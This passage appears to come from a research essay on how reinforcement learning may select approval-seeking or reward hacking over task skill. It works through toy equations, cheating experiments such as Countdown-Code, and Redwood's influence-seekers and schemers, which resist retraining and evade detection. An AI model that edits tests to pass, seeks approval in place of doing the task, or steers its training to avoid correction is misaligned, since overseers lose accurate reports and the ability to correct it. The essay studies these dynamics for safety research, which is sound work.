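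Approval-seeking is five times as successful, but the parameter for task skill grows about 22 times as fast as the one for p because 99% of attempts are practice at the task and only 1% are practice at seeking approval. In a numerical solution of the equations, approval-seeking rises from 1% to about 1.04% of attempts, then starts to fall when task skill overtakes it.

In a single environment, meaning one kind of task with its own judge, approval-seeking can still win if it starts out common enough or learns fast enough. If both kinds of attempt started at the same success rate, approval-seeking would have to learn more than 99 times as fast to pull ahead, because it gets 1/99 as much practice as task skill does.

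### How many environments it takes

Developers train a model in many environments at once, and some of what it learns in one transfers to the others. Working out what the judge wants could help everywhere, while a trick for parsing dates might help with only a few tasks. Suppose there are N identical environments, and approval-seeking transfers fully between them but task skill doesn't transfer at all. Then the parameter for p grows N times as fast as it would with one environment, while the parameter for task skill grows no faster. With the starting values above, 23 environments are enough for p's parameter to grow faster than task skill's.

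*Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of environments at which approval-seeking wins the "critical diversity". Setting the initial growth rates equal gives only a rough estimate of it, because the rates change during training. The table shows numerical solutions for the case where both the tendency to seek approval and the skill at it transfer fully.

| Environments | Result | Success of task skill when approval-seeking passes half of attempts |
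|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval-seeking peaks at 1.04% | Never happens |
| 15 | Approval-seeking peaks at about 5% | Never happens |
| 16 | Approval-seeking takes over | About 90% |
| 20 | Approval-seeking takes over | About 45% |

The critical diversity here is 16, well below 23, because the model also gets better at seeking approval by practicing it in every environment. If only the tendency to seek approval transferred, and the model had to learn the skill of seeking it separately in each environment, the critical diversity would be about 28.

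The last column shows that approval-seeking comes before competence with 20 environments, which fits the hypothesis. With 16, however, the model is already good at the tasks by the time approval-seeking takes over. A modest change in the training mix can therefore reverse the order, even though the equations stay the same.

Critical diversity also depends on how rare approval-seeking is at first. The ratio of the initial growth rates is l(1 − l)/[p(s − l)], or 0.225/p with these success rates. If approval-seeking starts out a tenth as common, it needs about ten times as many environments, so the boundary is a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. The post reports a similar line in simulations where the environments differ and more learning transfers between similar ones.

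The post concludes that more diverse training makes approval-seeking more likely to emerge. This follows if approval-seeking transfers much better than task skill, the assumption the calculation above depends on most.

### If task skill transfers too

General skills such as arithmetic, careful reading and planning help with many tasks. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that training an agent on many different tasks can let it do new ones without further practice. One commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking, so transfer alone can't distinguish the two kinds of attempt.

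A small amount of transfer in task skill changes the result. Suppose approval-seeking still transfers fully, but practice in one environment improves task skill in each of the others by a fraction f of what the same practice there would.

| Transfer of task skill, f | Environments needed for approval-seeking to win |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16 |
| 2% | About 22 |
| 5% | Roughly 60 to 75 |
| 7% or more | No number is enough |

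As the number of environments grows, the advantage that approval-seeking gets from transfer approaches 1/f. When f is 7%, this limit is about 14, which is less than the 15 to 16 that approval-seeking needs to win. If everything transfers equally well, adding identical environments only speeds up training and doesn't affect which one wins.

These limits apply to one set of starting values. When approval-seeking starts out rare, the argument from diversity works only if approval-seeking transfers many times better than task skill. If the model already sought approval in 10% of its attempts, a much smaller advantage would be enough.

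### Effort, and skills that build on each other

Another commenter wants the model to include the computation that each attempt takes. Currently, an easier approach can gain an advantage only through the starting values, the learning rates and the transfer. If the judge or the training method penalizes long answers, s and l should be success rates minus a penalty for effort.

Such a penalty matters most late in training. Once both kinds of attempt succeed 99% of the time, s − l is zero and the share of approval-seeking stops changing. The share then starts to fall if reasoning about the judge reduces reward by even 0.01 more than doing the task does, and rises if it saves effort. The commenter expects approval-seeking to win where it replaces many skills that take a lot of effort with one that takes little, and to lose where it depends on having those skills anyway.

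That dependence is also a problem for the equations, which treat the two success rates as separate. A model that identifies what the tests check still has to write a program that passes them, so better programming skill should also make its approval-seeking attempts more successful. *Physics of RL* mentions this possibility in a footnote and says it would make approval-seeking easier to reach.

For example, suppose that thinking about the judge rescues four in nine of the attempts that task skill alone would fail. The starting values are still 50% against 10%, but approval-seeking now stays ahead however good the model gets at the task. If the tendency to seek approval transfers fully between environments and task skill doesn't, then with 23 environments the model seeks approval in more than half of its attempts once task skill succeeds about half the time. With 15 environments, this happens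 only once task skill succeeds about 99% of the time. The dependence therefore makes approval-seeking more likely to win eventually, but it may win only when the model can already do the task and approval-seeking adds little.

### When skills stop improving

Task skill wins in the one-environment example only because it can improve. If s and l were fixed at 50% and 10%, approval-seeking would always win eventually, however rare it was at first. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of fixed patterns of behavior. If training can change only how often a model uses each pattern, every pattern with less than the highest average reward eventually disappears (Proposition 2.1). Among patterns that tie for the highest reward, the ones that start more common pull further ahead, much as Rad and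 colleagues found for equally rewarded answers.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested this kind of selection on a real network. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B. "Bob" did the reverse. The model used each role about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A, without rewarding the model for naming either role. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B.

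This shows that reward can select a whole pattern of behavior, including parts the reward didn't depend on. But the researchers installed both roles and made them equally common, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rare pattern could outpace a skill that was still improving.

Real skills improve for a while and then level off. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers a model with fixed success rates, which can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully or use a hack that the judge approves on all of them. When nearly all attempts still fail, faithful work grows faster than the hack if it starts out more than 25% more common, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Once faithful work dominates, the hack's extra 20 percentage points of reward gradually shift the model towards it, so with enough training the hack wins from any starting point.

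In that model, training improves task skill first, and cheating follows when skill reaches its limit. Real training also samples a limited number of attempts at each step, and Geodesic's simulations show that a few lucky early hacks can lead a run to the hack much sooner, even from a starting point that would otherwise stay safe for the whole run.

*Countdown-Code* shows how much the starting share can matter in practice. The models had to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and write the answer in a program. They could earn the same reward by editing the test or changing the problem. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, six learned to solve the puzzles and two learned to cheat.

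The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. All of these solutions had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several were cheating within 100 training steps, and one of the 7-billion-parameter models ended up cheating on over 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, still rarely cheated.

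To check that the cheats themselves were responsible, the researchers held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats from 5% to 20%. Models that saw a larger share generally started cheating earlier. The toy model also predicts that a higher starting share brings an earlier takeover. But the two halves of the experiment differ in how models cheat as well as how often they try, because imitation teaches a particular method. The 96% cheater overrode the test, as its examples did. A smaller model that discovered cheating without examples changed the target to a number it could reach.

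In some of these runs, the models started cheating when they stopped improving at the puzzles, as in Geodesic's model. In others, they abandoned correct solutions they had been able to produce. The models may have been cheating out of habit, and the equations would apply equally well to a habit if p were the share of attempts that used it.

### Does reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that training on reward doesn't necessarily produce a model that wants reward. Reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computation came before it. For example, rewarding a robot for putting trash away strengthens its ability to recognize trash and its tendency to fetch it. The robot needs no concept of reward for this to happen, and the training doesn't automatically give it one.

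The toy model partly supports this. Approval-seeking grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), so if the model being trained never thinks about reward, training can't reinforce the thought. If it thought about reward in only one attempt in a billion, approval-seeking would need over a hundred million environments to win under the assumptions above.

But language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites before their training on reward begins, so p is unlikely to be that small. Turner has since accepted that this weakens the original argument, but still predicts that ordinary training won't make a model value the reward signal for its own sake. Measurements of the o3 run show that behavior became more sensitive to beliefs about the grader, which is evidence that training can reinforce thoughts about the grader.

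The two claims are compatible because Turner's is narrower. His covers only models that value reward for its own sake, which would rather get a higher reward without completing the task than complete the task without the reward. *Physics of RL* counts any attempt in which the model reasons about how to earn reward and then acts on that reasoning, whatever its final aim.

### Other goals that training would select

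A model that thinks about how training will judge it may pursue something other than reward. Redwood Research uses "fitness-seeker" for any model that pursues its own selection by training, or a close cause of that selection. Reward over a whole task is one such goal, but Redwood's essay argues that there is no special reason to expect training to produce that goal rather than another.

One alternative is a model that cares only about the consequences for its current action. Many training methods reinforce the action at step t according to its return, the reward from that step onwards:

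Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and a model that seeks return behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole task. If rewards arrive along the way, the two models can behave differently. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for its first step and 0 afterwards. The total reward for the task is 1, but the return for every later step is 0. Training is based on the return, so it slightly favors the model that seeks return.

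Another possibility is an influence-seeker, a model that seeks influence over how the AI behaves once people use it. It pursues reward in training because reward helps preserve its way of thinking. If developers honestly offered to let a model set its own reward to the maximum, a reward-seeker should accept even if they would then retrain it, while an influence-seeker should refuse to avoid retraining. Developers who retrain every model that accepts may therefore select for influence-seekers, which are harder to detect.

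Schemers, models that seek influence to achieve some further goal, would behave similarly. Redwood's essay suggests that training may gradually remove the reasoning that connects reward to the further goal, since the model only needs to pursue reward during training. A collection of narrow habits could also earn as much reward as any of these goals.

These alternatives may be about as likely as reward-seeking, because they earn the same or nearly the same reward and are about as simple. The equations in *Physics of RL* can't distinguish them from reward-seeking, because the paper groups together all models that reason about earning reward, whether they want it for its own sake or as a means to something else. In a second model by Geodesic, two patterns of thought lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. The pattern that starts out more common wins, but the training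 results look the same whichever one it is.

The motives of capable models are hard to test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that almost any question that involved reward led the o3 checkpoint to reason at length about the test's real purpose, including what the testers would want it to think they wanted.

### Measurements that would decide

No one has tested the toy model's equations on a real training run. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small experiments in which researchers control the quantities, because too many factors interact in a frontier run. They would choose environments where thinking about reward helps, train a language model to think about reward at a known starting rate, then run reinforcement learning on one environment at a time. This would show whether a larger advantage leads to faster growth, as the equations predict.

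The most informative thing to measure would be how well approval-seeking and task skill each transfer between environments. After training a model on one environment, researchers could check how much more often it seeks approval in the others, and how much better it has become at their tasks when it isn't seeking approval. With the starting values used here, approval-seeking would have to transfer about 15 times as well as task skill to win. A ratio of 2 or 3 would be strong evidence against the argument from diversity, unless approval-seeking was already common.

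Researchers would also need to know how often a model seeks approval, which its written reasoning doesn't always show. On tests designed to tempt two checkpoints related to o3, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of responses but final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without any such reasoning in the text. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs about the grader, but this measures how strongly the model's behavior depends on those beliefs, which isn't the same as p.

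Comparing success rates can also mislead. If a model thinks about the judge mainly when a task is hard, those attempts will fail more often even if the thinking helps. Researchers would have to encourage this thinking in some attempts and suppress it in others on the same tasks, then compare the results. Repeating this throughout training would show whether approval-seeking has an advantage while the model is still weak, and whether that advantage shrinks as task skill improves.

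Researchers could test the prediction about diversity by training copies of one model for the same number of steps on 1, 10 and 100 environments, then finding the lowest starting rate from which approval-seeking takes over in each case. If the toy model is right and task skill transfers poorly, that rate should fall roughly tenfold with each tenfold increase in environments. If task skill transfers well, the rate should level off or stay the same.
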